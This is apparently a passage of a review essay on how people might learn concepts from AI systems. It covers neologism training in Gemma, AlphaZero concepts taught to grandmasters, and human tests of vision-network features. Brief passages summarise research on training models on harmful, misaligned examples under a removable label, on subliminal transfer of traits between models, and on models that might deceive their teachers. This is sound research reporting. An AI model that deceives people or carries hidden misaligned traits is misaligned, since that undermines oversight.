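Another difficulty arose with the word for frequent use of "like". The questionnaire contained the new word, so Gemma's replies were full of "like". Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini based its summary on this behaviour and not on anything Gemma stated about it. The same could have happened with flattery, since Gemma complimented the questioner throughout. Such a summary can still be useful, but a person could have written it after reading a few of the model's ordinary answers.

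### "Lack" and other machine-only synonyms

The idea of plug-in evaluation came from an early trial in which researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the single-sentence word. The output included an invented claim that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed "no", "lack", "absence", "void" and others. According to the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, the researchers had hoped for something like "concise" and took the list for a failure.

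Hewitt and colleagues then tried ending questions with "Give me a lack answer". The mean length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been given the new word, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Gemma's recipe for tiramisu was a short introduction followed by "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." They call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that looks odd or unrelated to people but reliably makes a model behave as the new word does. Another example is "unrivaled", which closed 25% of the gap for flattery.

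"Lack" is only a partial synonym for the new word. It closes 65% of the gap measured in the table, compared with 98% for the new word. In a later trial Gemma offered "statement", which closes 86% and which any English speaker would connect with a single sentence. The blog post argues that "lack" still describes the new word better than "single-sentence" does, because it reproduces the terse tone. That may be right, but the evidence for the tone is only a few sample answers.

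Some of the odd synonyms probably reflect the word the embedding was copied from. For the "like" word, whose embedding the researchers had copied from "single", Gemma listed "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". None of these made Gemma use "like" much more often. For the short-answer word, which started from "accurate", the list included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Asking for an "accurate" answer did shorten Gemma's answers, from 787 words to 597, but Gemma already responded to "accurate" that way before the new word was trained. Training the new word several times from different starting words would show which synonyms belong to the concept, since those should turn up every time.

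The "machine-only" part of the term also needs testing. The researchers relied on their own sense of English to judge that people would not connect "lack" with brevity. But someone guessing what a "lack answer" is might well think of an answer that leaves things out.

### Three words learned together

People can request most of the concepts so far in a few words. In a further experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained three words at once, for short answers, answers with more numbers, and answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. The third is the closest they come to a machine's own concept, because Gemini's probabilities define it instead of a human description. An answer qualified for the third word if its average log-probability per byte was at least 0.03 higher than the reference answer's, which makes it roughly 3% more probable per character.

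The researchers also trained on requests that combined the new words, using answers that had more than one of these properties. They compared the result with a prompt containing five examples. On the "more probable" concept alone, the new word succeeded for 67% of questions and the prompt for 28%. On all three concepts together, the new words scored 0.48 and the prompt 0.39, using an average that a single weak concept pulls down sharply. The prompt did better on the short-answer concept alone, succeeding for 92% of questions compared with 74% for the new word.

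Gemini tends to find short answers more probable, so the word for "more probable" might have come to mean little more than "short". The rates for the new words help to separate the two:

| Words in the request | Answers that were short | Answers that were more probable |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 74% | 72% |
| More probable | 63% | 67% |
| Short, more probable | 66% | 74% |
| Numerical | 5% | 10% |
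| Numerical, more probable | 4% | 24% |

A request for short answers produced probable ones at least as often as a request for probable answers did, so much of the word's learned meaning seems to be brevity. The last two rows show that brevity is not all of it. Adding the word to a request for numbers raised the share of more probable answers from 10% to 24%, though hardly any of the answers were short. Hewitt and colleagues use the low share of short answers in the last row to argue against the brevity explanation, but the word also succeeds least often there. The rest of its meaning is unclear, and the experiment measured only whether the model could produce such answers, not whether it could describe them.

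### What a person would learn

The researchers supplied all seven main concepts themselves, using prompts such as "Be as concise as possible". This was sensible for a first test because they could check the descriptions against a known answer, but it also meant that none of the concepts needed a new word. The method requires a collection of responses that show the concept, so someone who wanted to name an unfamiliar one would first have to find it inside the model and gather such responses.

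Plug-in evaluation measures a description's effect on a model, so it can overrate or underrate how useful the description is to a reader. "Lack" works on Gemma and Gemini but would mean little to most readers. For the long-answer word, Gemma produced "detailed" and "lengthy", two of the clearest descriptions in the study, which give a reader an almost exact idea of the concept. Both did poorly in plug-in evaluation. Asking for a "detailed" answer made Gemma's answers slightly shorter than usual (733 words instead of 778), and "lengthy" closed only 13% of the gap.

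Later work has mostly developed new words to control models. Park and colleagues trained words for short answers and for child-friendly answers in the model Mistral 7B, and compared them with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model's weights. Each new word has 4,096 numbers to train, compared with about 3.4 million for their add-on.

| Method | Gap closed, short answers | Gap closed, child-friendly answers |
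|---|---|---|
| New word | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| LoRA | −16.5% | 60.3% |
| Plain instruction in the prompt | 94.8% | 85.7% |

The −16.5% comes from answers in which the LoRA model repeated itself until it hit the length limit. By the median answer, it closed 86.9%. Park and colleagues call the comparison limited because they used the same training settings for both methods and did not tune them for LoRA. The last row is more relevant here, as it shows that when people can already describe a concept, a plain instruction does as well as a new word or better. When Park and colleagues used both new words in one request, the score for child-friendliness fell to 23.4%, so new words do not always combine well.

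Park and colleagues let their model write the new word as well as read it. When they asked it what child-friendly answers were, it sometimes made up words, such as "Poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy to understand. They suspect that these were failed attempts to write the new word.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, train the model to use the word correctly in its own writing. They start with pairs of answers to the same question, one with a harmful trait and one without, which serve as near-misses. They then add training questions that require the model to name the behaviour in a passage, decide whether the word applies, or choose the change that would make it stop applying. A person who could answer such questions would understand the concept well.

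Their purpose, however, is to keep the word away from people. They train a model on harmful examples labelled with the new word, so that it associates the harmful behaviour with that word, and then remove the word before release. In one test, typing an English phrase made 32% of a model's answers misaligned when that phrase had been the training label, but only 0.1% when the removed word had been the label. The method failed for flattery-like agreement and for harassment. In their review of work on neologisms, Africa and Holmes mention follow-ups on steering models and on combining skills, but none in which people learn a concept from a new word.

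As a next step, Hewitt and colleagues suggest training a new word on number sequences like those in subliminal learning, which can pass a love of owls from one model to another, and then asking the model what the word means. If the model answered "owls", that would show that a model can put into words a concept that no reader could find in the training data.

### Teaching by conversation

A one-off description cannot adjust to what a reader already knows. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a model teach its concepts in conversation, keeping track of what the person understands and offering help before the person asks. In one of their examples, all hypothetical, a language model with AlphaZero's skill coaches a chess player who understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. The model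 introduces a new word for a superhuman concept, sets puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone, answers questions, and uses quizzes to find gaps in the player's understanding. Zhu and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for a teacher who doesn't know the learner, except that here the machine is the teacher.

Kim and colleagues propose a prediction test to find out whether a person has learned a machine's concept. A concept here is any property that a function of the machine defines. It can be as familiar as whether the model would refuse a request, or as unfamiliar as "superhuman chess strategy concept 37". The person predicts whether the concept is present in each of a set of new cases, and is scored on how often the predictions match the machine's classifications. If no one can query the machine for these classifications, the fallback is to measure task performance, such as whether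 a player's chess rating improves.

The prediction test would catch failures that plug-in evaluation misses. The description of the wrong-answer word, for example, mentions random strings and misspellings. A reader who had only that description would probably decide that the concept was absent from a fluent answer naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, and would lose a point. A reader who had the word "detailed" for the long-answer concept would do well. For "lack", one could run the test by showing people pairs of answers and asking which one the word had produced.

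A score needs a baseline. If only 10 of 100 chess positions show a concept, a player who always answers "absent" is right 90% of the time. The test should contain similar numbers of positive and negative cases, including some near-misses, and the player should also take a version of it before the lesson. Even a high score would not show that the player can use the concept, since recognising a plan in a finished line of play is easier than finding it during a game.

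Kim and colleagues acknowledge that results are hard to replicate, because the person's replies shape each lesson and no two are alike. They suggest using language models as stand-ins for human learners while developing a method, because this is quick and cheap. Machine-only synonyms are a reason for caution. If a stand-in responded perfectly to "lack", researchers might conclude that the lesson worked, even if a person would not understand it. Teaching this way also relies on a cooperative model. For high-stakes uses in which a model might be deceptive, Kim and colleagues recommend examining its internals directly.

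### What a model can put into words

A more basic difficulty is that models often can't explain their own behavior. Kim and colleagues compare them to native speakers who form correct sentences but can't state the rules of grammar. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, examines how much of a model's internal information the model can report, mainly using the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

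They computed a direction in each layer's activations for every token in the model's vocabulary. Moving an activation in this direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, immediately or later in the text. They averaged the effect over 1,000 varied texts to capture a general tendency to produce the token rather than one specific to a single context. Typically, no more than about 25 of these directions are strongly active at any moment.

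The researchers then measured how much of a concept lies along these directions. To get a vector for each concept, they took the model's activation when asked to talk about it and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then rebuilt the vector as closely as they could from 16 word directions, which typically accounted for 6 to 7% of its variance.

To compare the two parts, they told the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they replaced one item with another in its activations, for example soccer with rugby. The new item reached the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials when they swapped the part made of word directions, but in only 5% when they swapped the remainder, scaled to the same size. The remainder's effect disappeared when they held the word directions fixed, so it seems to influence the model's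 answer only through those directions.

Some of this follows from the method, because the researchers chose the word directions for their effect on the model's output. They could not have known in advance how little the other 93% contributes to a report. The model still uses that 93%, however. In another experiment, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When the researchers asked for the next word, the model gave an adjective, but the direction for "adjective" was not among the most active ones. When they asked what part of speech came next, the direction became prominent while the model read the same passage. The model could therefore use information without having it ready to report, and the right question made it reportable. A person learning an unfamiliar concept in conversation may not know which question to ask.

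All the concepts in these experiments have ordinary names. The method finds one direction per token, so in its basic form it misses any concept that lacks a single-token word, and it cannot show whether a model could report a machine-unique concept. A neologism might make this testable. Africa and Holmes give their new word an output, which is all the Anthropic method needs to compute a direction for it. One could train such a word on responses that score high on an unnamed concept vector, then check whether the word's direction becomes active on new texts that contain the concept and whether altering that direction changes the model's reports.

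## The study with four chess grandmasters

Schut and colleagues presented four chess grandmasters with the AlphaZero concepts that had passed their teachability and novelty filters. All four were former or current world champions, in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. The 2025 article keeps them anonymous, but the blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* lists them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The researchers chose them because they suspected that only the strongest players could learn a machine-unique concept. Their strength also helps establish novelty, since an idea new to a world champion is probably new to everyone else.

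Kramnik already knew AlphaZero well. He had examined its games for McGrath and colleagues, and had written papers about it with three of the researchers who ran the grandmaster study. Nobody outside the project knows which scores are his, so there is no way to check whether this experience affected them.

### Three phases

In Phase 1, each player received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts and chose a move in each puzzle. In Phase 2, the player saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's main line and, according to the blog post, a few relevant side variations. Schut and colleagues left out verbal explanations because a method for generating them can introduce its own errors. In Phase 3, the players were tested on new puzzles from the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players also wrote a summary of their thinking in each phase.

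The researchers divided the puzzles between Phase 1 and Phase 3 at random. They gave each player different concepts, so they could test 13 concepts with four people without taking too much of anyone's time. But each concept had only one learner, so if a player did badly on a concept, nobody can tell whether the concept was hard to learn or the player was tired.

The puzzles also came without labels, so a player who looked at 12 solutions in Phase 2 did not know which ones belonged together. Even a player who knew that they formed three groups of four would have had 5,775 ways to sort them. To learn a concept, a player therefore first had to notice that four of the 12 positions had something in common. A player could have learned a general lesson, such as "AlphaZero likes quiet moves that look too slow", without sorting the puzzles.

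### What the players scored

Schut and colleagues report how many puzzles each player solved. The percentages below follow from those counts.

| Player | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

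The article gives player 4's improvement as 6 percentage points, which matches a score of 7 out of 16, not 7 out of 15. Either the 15 is a misprint or one puzzle was dropped from the test after the percentage was calculated. The discrepancy makes little difference to the total.

All four players improved, and together they solved nearly twice as many puzzles after the lesson as before it. If the answers were independent of one another and the lesson had no effect, a change at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 50 such studies.

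But the answers are not independent. A player who grasps one idea may solve three of its puzzles at once, and those three successes are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. A player's answers in Phase 3 also all depend on how much time they had that day and how seriously they took the task. One remedy is to treat each concept as a single observation. Schut and colleagues do this and find that players solved on average 0.85 more puzzles per concept in Phase 3, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in that average) of 0.12. On those figures, the improvement is about seven standard errors above zero, which would be overwhelming evidence of improvement.

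The published standard error of 0.12 cannot be right if the other published numbers are. Players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and did worse on 2. The changes are whole numbers of puzzles and add up to 11. The standard error is smallest, at 0.32, if players improved by two puzzles on five concepts and by one on three, stayed level on three and did worse by one on two. So the average improvement is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, and the chance of a result this extreme without any effect is again at least about 1 in 50.

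Treating each player as a single observation weakens the evidence further. If a player were as likely to get worse as to get better, all four would improve in one study out of 16. Player 1 also accounts for 5 of the 11 additional puzzles solved. Without that player, the scores rise from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, a difference that chance would produce about one time in seven even if all the answers were independent. The scores probably rose for some reason other than luck, but four players are too few to be sure.

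Schut and colleagues are inconsistent about how much they claim. In the article's abstract, they write that they "show" that machine-unique knowledge can be transferred to human experts. In the text, they call the improvement statistically significant but also write that a larger study is needed to draw statistical conclusions. In the abstract on the website of their research group at Oxford, they call the experiment a "preliminary human study" and a proof of concept, which fits the data better.

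### A concept that one player partly learned

The article describes one of the taught concepts in detail, the one behind the bishop move 9.Bg5. The player who studied it solved none of its four puzzles in Phase 1 and two of four in Phase 3.

In the 9.Bg5 puzzle, the player answered 9.Be3 in Phase 1. This move brings a new piece into the game and supports the centre, as chess books recommend. AlphaZero first provokes the pawn move to h6, on which its later queen sacrifice depends. In the line the player saw in Phase 2, the two sides then trade knights in the centre and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black moves a knight out of a bishop's way so that the bishop attacks the queen. White captures the knight instead of saving the queen, then captures the bishop after it takes the queen.

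White also has a more ordinary reason to want Black's pawn on h6. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, after 9.Be3 Black can trade a pair of knights and prepare to push the f-pawn, with a good position. That push is less effective once the h-pawn is on h6. A strong player could choose 9.Bg5 for this reason alone, without ever considering a queen sacrifice.

The companion puzzle, in which White's best move is 21.Qd2, is harder to explain. Little seems to happen for several moves after the queen moves to d2. Then White pushes the pawn that shields the king and lets Black's queen take it with check. When the line ends, 11 moves after 21.Qd2, White has given up three pawns and a knight and made only two captures, yet AlphaZero considers White better. The player missed 21.Qd2 too, but after seeing the solution called it useful because it keeps a black knight out of e4, protects a pawn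 on f4 and puts the queen on a better square in case White later pushes the pawn in front of the king. The player described that pawn push as "not natural".

Two of the player's three reasons are ones a chess teacher might give a club player. Somebody could therefore find a move like 21.Qd2 without learning anything from AlphaZero, and the move would still count as a success for the concept in the study. Only the push of the shielding pawn seems new, but it comes five moves later, and nobody tested whether the player would have found it.

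A rise from 0 to 2 out of 4 could be due to chance. If the player could have solved exactly two of the concept's eight puzzles from the start and the lesson taught nothing, the random division would still put both of those puzzles in Phase 3 in 15 of 70 cases, or 21% of the time. Schut and colleagues conclude only that they "speculate" the concept is learnable, and one player's two correct moves don't support a much stronger conclusion.

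Chess players who looked at the two puzzles had trouble seeing what connects them. In the discussion below *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, one reader said they could not understand or articulate the concept even after seeing both positions and the related human concepts. Another quoted the researchers' description, which is broad enough to cover a large part of good chess. The post's author replied that the concept may be a mixture of familiar ones and that more examples would be needed to identify it.

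The first reader then asked whether something that nobody can articulate is a concept at all, or just a jumble of information in AlphaZero's weights. It can be a concept under Schut and colleagues' definition, which requires only that it can be taught and that it helps. Another participant noted that strong human players, too, often act on ideas they cannot put into words. But if nobody can describe the concept, almost all the evidence for it has to come from the change in people's play, so a scoring rule that accepts the right move for an unrelated reason is a serious weakness.

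### Were some concepts harder to learn than others?

The article's main text gives no worked example of a concept on which a player failed to improve. Schut and colleagues suggest that results may have differed between concepts because some puzzles are harder than others, some concepts are harder to teach, and players sometimes overthink. They take the 8 concepts with higher scores as a sign that people could learn most of the concepts.

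The same figures are just what one would expect if no concept differed from any other. Suppose that on every concept a player had a 25% chance of solving each puzzle in Phase 1 and a 47% chance in Phase 3. With only four puzzles per phase, luck would still make the results uneven. The expected numbers of concepts can be worked out from these two percentages:

| | Better in Phase 3 | Same | Worse |
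|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Expected, same improvement on every concept | 8.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Expected, no improvement on any concept | 4.6 | 3.7 | 4.6 |

The close match in the first two rows is partly a coincidence and does not prove that the improvement was uniform. The calculation also ignores differences in the players' starting scores. Still, the figures give no reason to think that the two concepts with lower scores were unlearnable, or that the players had learned only the other eight. A general lesson about AlphaZero's play would also produce a uniform improvement.

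The players' remarks do little to separate these possibilities. The players called the ideas "clever" and "something new", and one described a solution as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". These comments are good evidence that the moves surprised the grandmasters, but weaker evidence that they learned from them, because a person can admire a solution without being able to find the next one. The written summaries from Phase 3 might help more. A chess expert who did not know which phase a summary came from could judge whether it described AlphaZero's plan or a different way of arriving at the move. The article reports no such analysis, and for privacy reasons the researchers have not released the players' individual answers.

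### Other reasons why scores might rise

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that puzzles vary in difficulty. They split the puzzles at random, so this could not systematically favour Phase 3. With four puzzles on each side, Phase 3 could still have received considerably easier ones by chance, but this is part of the chance variation in the figures above, so it is not a separate objection.

Ordinary practice is also unlikely to explain much. These players have solved chess problems since childhood, so another dozen would hardly make them better at it. They may have tried harder, however, since a world champion who has just learned that 9 of 12 answers were wrong has a reason to spend longer on the next set.

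More troubling, the players may have learned what kind of answer the researchers wanted. Suppose that in every puzzle a grandmaster considers one natural move and one odd-looking quiet move, and that AlphaZero chooses the natural move in 25% of the puzzles, the quiet one in 50%, and something else in the rest. A player who always picks the natural move scores 25%. If the player switches to the quiet move after seeing the solutions, the score rises to 50%, even though the player has learned only a preference for odd-looking moves. The study's results were close to this.

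Schut and colleagues call this possibility priming. They reply that top players routinely look for non-obvious ideas, and so should be harder to prime than weaker players. That is a fair point, but in Phase 1 the players' habits led them to AlphaZero's move only a quarter of the time. They may have seen many of the odd moves and rejected them, and after Phase 2 they had a good reason to reject fewer.

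Such a general lesson might be that AlphaZero, as the researchers describe it, puts less weight on material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. Both differences affect many kinds of position, and a grandmaster could pick them up from a dozen solutions without sorting the puzzles into concepts. The grandmaster would still have learned something from a machine, perhaps something valuable, but this would not show that the 13 concept vectors correspond to 13 things that people can learn.

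The objection in *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* that strong players may know an idea but miss the calculation also applies to the scores. The post's author adds that weighing several ideas against each other is often harder than finding them. This explains the low scores in Phase 1 better than the later rise, because nobody's ability to calculate improves much from looking at 12 solutions. To explain Phase 3, the objection has to be combined with priming. The players would have calculated no better than before, but spent their effort on moves they would normally have dismissed early. Deciding which moves deserve attention is a large part of chess skill, so even this would be a kind of learning. The question would again be whether they had learned to do it for particular concepts or for odd moves in general.

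Scoring players by their agreement with AlphaZero adds another difficulty. A player whose move is almost as good as AlphaZero's gets no credit, and a player who switches from one good move to another appears to improve if AlphaZero chose the second. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so agreeing with it will usually mean playing better. Agreement and move quality are nearly the same measure in positions such as the one where the queen retreats to c1, where Schut and colleagues report that only one plan keeps the advantage. In other positions, it would be safer to have a strong program measure how much worse the player's move is than the best one. Anyone could do this for new players with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero that still competes at the highest level.

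Another doubt is that some players may already have known part of what they were there to learn. Schut and colleagues used a threshold of 20% agreement with AlphaZero for student networks, and only player 1 was below it overall in Phase 1. The comparison is rough, because the threshold applied to a network's first preference, not the move chosen after the search.

### The missing comparison

Schut and colleagues used a random-position control with student networks but describe no equivalent for the grandmasters. All four grandmasters studied prototypes and took a test on the concepts they had studied. Their scores therefore cannot separate the effect of learning a concept from the effect of seeing a dozen AlphaZero solutions of any kind. This limitation matters more because networks that trained on prototypes also got better at random positions.

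*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), a study of chess teaching, includes such a comparison. Participants learned two basic forms of attack. In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once, and in a pin, a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. During practice, participants received recommended moves with no explanation, with a real explanation, or with a placebo, which was worded like an explanation but gave no useful information. Everyone then took a test in which each puzzle required two correct moves in a row, which is a little harder to do by chance than finding one. Forks and pins are standard beginner material, and people wrote the explanations, so the study doesn't test whether a machine can teach something new. But its design would suit the grandmaster experiment. The placebo would be AlphaZero's lines for positions unrelated to the concept,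 because they would look just like the real lesson.

As an even easier control, Schut and colleagues could have added puzzles to Phase 3 from concepts that the player had not studied. They could then have compared each player's results on studied and unstudied concepts, for which the rival explanations would predict different results. The test should also include near-misses in which the natural move is right.

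| Reason for the improvement | Studied concepts | Unstudied concepts | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player learned the concepts | Better | Little change | Little change, or better |
| The player now prefers odd-looking moves | Better | Equally better | Worse |
| The player tries harder | Better | Equally better | Better |

To control for differences in difficulty, half of the players would study one set of concepts and half the other, so that each concept was familiar to only some of them. Half of each group would also take the Phase 3 puzzles first. Asking players for the next two or three moves as well would show whether someone who found 21.Qd2 had also planned the later pawn push.

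Such an experiment would need more than four players. Suppose half of the 22-point rise came from the concepts themselves and half from general causes. Players would then score 11 points higher on the concepts they had studied than on the others. With 12 test puzzles of each kind, luck alone makes one player's difference vary by about 20 points, so the experiment would need 25 to 30 players for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. It would need more if answers to puzzles on the same concept tend to be right or wrong together. There are too few world champions for this, but there are well over a thousand grandmasters. Schut and colleagues caution that players below the very top may need a different kind of teaching from prototypes alone.

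As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication with more players. Schut and colleagues released all the prototypes they used with the grandmasters, although AlphaZero's code and games remain proprietary. A researcher could therefore run a replication without access to AlphaZero, by showing players the solutions for some of the 13 concepts and testing them on all 13.

Schut and colleagues also suspect that the players would have learned more with unlimited time, and they propose letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies. A player who had answered 9.Be3 could then find out what is wrong with it, which the published lines for 9.Bg5 do not show. The player could also try the queen sacrifice with the pawn still on h7 and see it fail. In effect, players would create their own near-misses, choosing ones that address what they had misunderstood.

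## Experiments in which people learn visual concepts from images

Researchers who study vision networks can run experiments with hundreds or thousands of participants because almost anyone can look at photographs, whereas very few people play chess well enough to use AlphaZero's concepts. Most of these experiments test one unit at a time, meaning a small part of a network whose response to an image is a single number. Participants look at images that activate the unit and then predict its response to other images. Kim and colleagues later proposed a similar prediction test for conversations with language models.

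### Choosing between two images

Researchers used to illustrate units mainly with synthetic images. A program makes one by starting from random pixels and gradually changing them to raise the unit's activation. A photograph of a dog on a lawn might activate a unit because of the dog or because of the grass. Researchers hoped that a synthetic image would contain only the features that activated the unit.

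*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared natural images with feature visualizations, using GoogLeNet, an image classifier from the mid-2010s. On one side of the screen, participants saw nine images that activated a unit very strongly, and on the other side, nine that activated it very weakly. In the middle were two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range. Participants had to pick the one that activated the unit strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

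In the first experiment, 10 people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic examples and 92% of the time with photographs. Without any examples they were close to 50%. In a second experiment with 23 people, the scores were 72% and 91%. Participants who knew about neural networks did no better than those who didn't. When people saw just one strongly activating photograph and no weak ones, they were right 73% of the time. Adding more photographs helped, and so did adding weakly activating ones, which is consistent with the theory of teaching by example.

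Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could to find an upper limit on how helpful the examples are. They were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and they could not explain how the participants had done it.

### Larger networks and harder questions

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, from the same research group, used this test in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) to find out whether better networks are easier to understand. They tested 767 units from nine networks, which had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and were trained on 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

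Participants scored about 80% on every network when the examples were photographs. No newer network was easier than GoogLeNet, the oldest. Networks that classified images more like people do were no easier either.

The 80% score depends on the two new photographs coming from the extreme ends of the unit's range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme photographs. In the mildest version, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, so about one photograph in 100 would have activated the unit more. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. The researchers also found that activations tapered off smoothly with no separate cluster at the top, which suggests that the most extreme photographs are not a distinct group with a different cause.

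So participants could recognise the few images that activate a unit most, but knew much less about how it responds to other images.

### What a correct choice shows

A later experiment casts doubt on even the easy version. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on two of the nine networks but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000. These photographs give almost no information about what activates the unit, so participants should have been guessing. They were right 60.0% of the time for one network (62 people) and 53.6% for the other (46 people).

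Colin and colleagues think participants worked by elimination. If the weakly activating examples all show corn, and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, the other must be the answer. The two networks originally scored 83% and 80%. They score about 23 and 26 points above the new baselines, respectively, which reverses their order.

The subtraction slightly oversimplifies, because it assumes that what people learn from the weak examples adds to what they learn from the strong ones. Elimination is also a legitimate way to predict a unit's response, but it fails when neither new photograph shows corn, and a person who relies on it has no idea what the unit responds to.

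Three different abilities can produce a correct answer in tests like these: matching by appearance, predicting a unit's responses, and using the concept. Suppose that a unit responds to stripes and that all nine strong examples show zebras. A person who sees a new zebra next to a teapot will pick the zebra because it looks like the examples, possibly without thinking about stripes. Someone who can predict the unit's responses would also expect it to respond to a striped deckchair and not to a white horse. Someone who can use the concept might tell two similar species of fish apart by their stripes, a task that doesn't involve the network.

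*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines two separate measures of how much explanations help people. "Explanation utility" is how much more often people correctly predict a model's behavior on new inputs with an explanation than without one. "Debugging utility" is how much more often they fix a model's error, which requires them to use what they know.

The two-image test can't separate matching from prediction unless the researcher chooses photographs for that purpose, such as the deckchair and the white horse. It doesn't test use. It also doesn't require participants to remember anything, because the examples stay on the screen, and in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues no participant saw the same unit twice.

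### Pointing at a feature

For their main experiment, Colin and colleagues dropped the choice between two images. They also replaced single units with features from sparse autoencoders, the method researchers use to get candidate concepts from language models. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, and the features are meant to separate these things.

Each participant saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, with heat maps marking where it was active, and one synthetic image. The participant then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In another version, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

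The score for a click depends on how the activation at that pixel compares with the activations at the other pixels in the photograph. A click on a pixel with average activation scores 50 out of 100. If the average is higher than the activation at 60% of the pixels, a click on a pixel with higher activation than 90% of them scores 50 + 50 × 3/4 = 87.5, because 90% is three quarters of the way from 60% to 100%.

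| Network | What it was trained on | Clicks (0 to 100) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Images with category labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Images with category labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
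| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Colin and colleagues treat 50 as the score for chance, which is only approximate. Random clicks average 50 if half the pixels have below-average activation. When a feature is active in one small spot, most pixels are below average, and if 80% are, random clicks average 35. A more useful baseline would come from people who click without having seen any examples, but the article's main text doesn't report such a group. These people might score rather well by always clicking on the animal in the middle, because the features were among the most important for classifying the photograph.

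People felt most confident about DINOv2's features, although they located these least accurately and described them least consistently. This is a reason for caution about studies that rely on impressions, such as *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). In that study, four people and two AI models rated synthetic images of 100 features from 1 to 4 for how clearly the images conveyed a shared concept. Such ratings can show which method makes clearer images, but people may still get the wrong idea of a feature from a clear image.

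The four networks in the lower rows are newer and mostly more capable than ViT-B, but all scored lower. Colin and colleagues suggest that these networks may have developed "superhuman" features, which are useful for the task but hard for people to understand. These would be visual counterparts of AlphaZero's machine-unique concepts.

Their own data suggest a more mundane explanation, since the click scores correlated best with how concentrated a feature's activation was (a rank correlation of 0.91, though over only six networks). A feature for dim indoor light, however familiar, would be active across the whole photograph, and nobody would know where to click. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2. ViT-S and ViT-B also had an advantage, because they learned to sort photographs into categories that people had named. A low score therefore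 doesn't show that a feature stands for something people have no concept of.

### Naming a feature and predicting it

People who can name a feature sensibly may still predict its responses imprecisely. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) reports a small survey on two features from a vision network. Most participants gave the features sensible names, "branches" and "water". They then predicted how strongly each feature would respond to new images. The correlation between predicted and actual responses averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. Knowing that a feature responds to water evidently leaves a lot open, such as whether a puddle counts or how much of the image water must cover.

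Gemma, given only written captions of parts of the images, reached 0.66 and 0.88. Chiaburu and colleagues take the survey as support for using a language model in place of people, because Gemma and the people tended to do well on the same images. This support is weak, since the correlation was 0.62 over 14 images, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. Gemma also did better than the people, so a researcher who used it in their place would probably overestimate what people can learn.

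Chiaburu and colleagues also compared several automatic measures of how interpretable a feature is. One of these, the monosemanticity score, is high when the images that activate a feature resemble one another. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the score agrees fairly well with human perception. When people judged which of two sets of images was more uniform, their answers matched the score in 79.0% of cases. But across 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset, Chiaburu and colleagues found no clear correlation between the score and how well Gemma could predict the features. This may be partly because the captions lose visual detail, but it is also what one would expect if the similarity of a feature's images and the feature's predictability are different things.

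### Words, photographs and altered photographs

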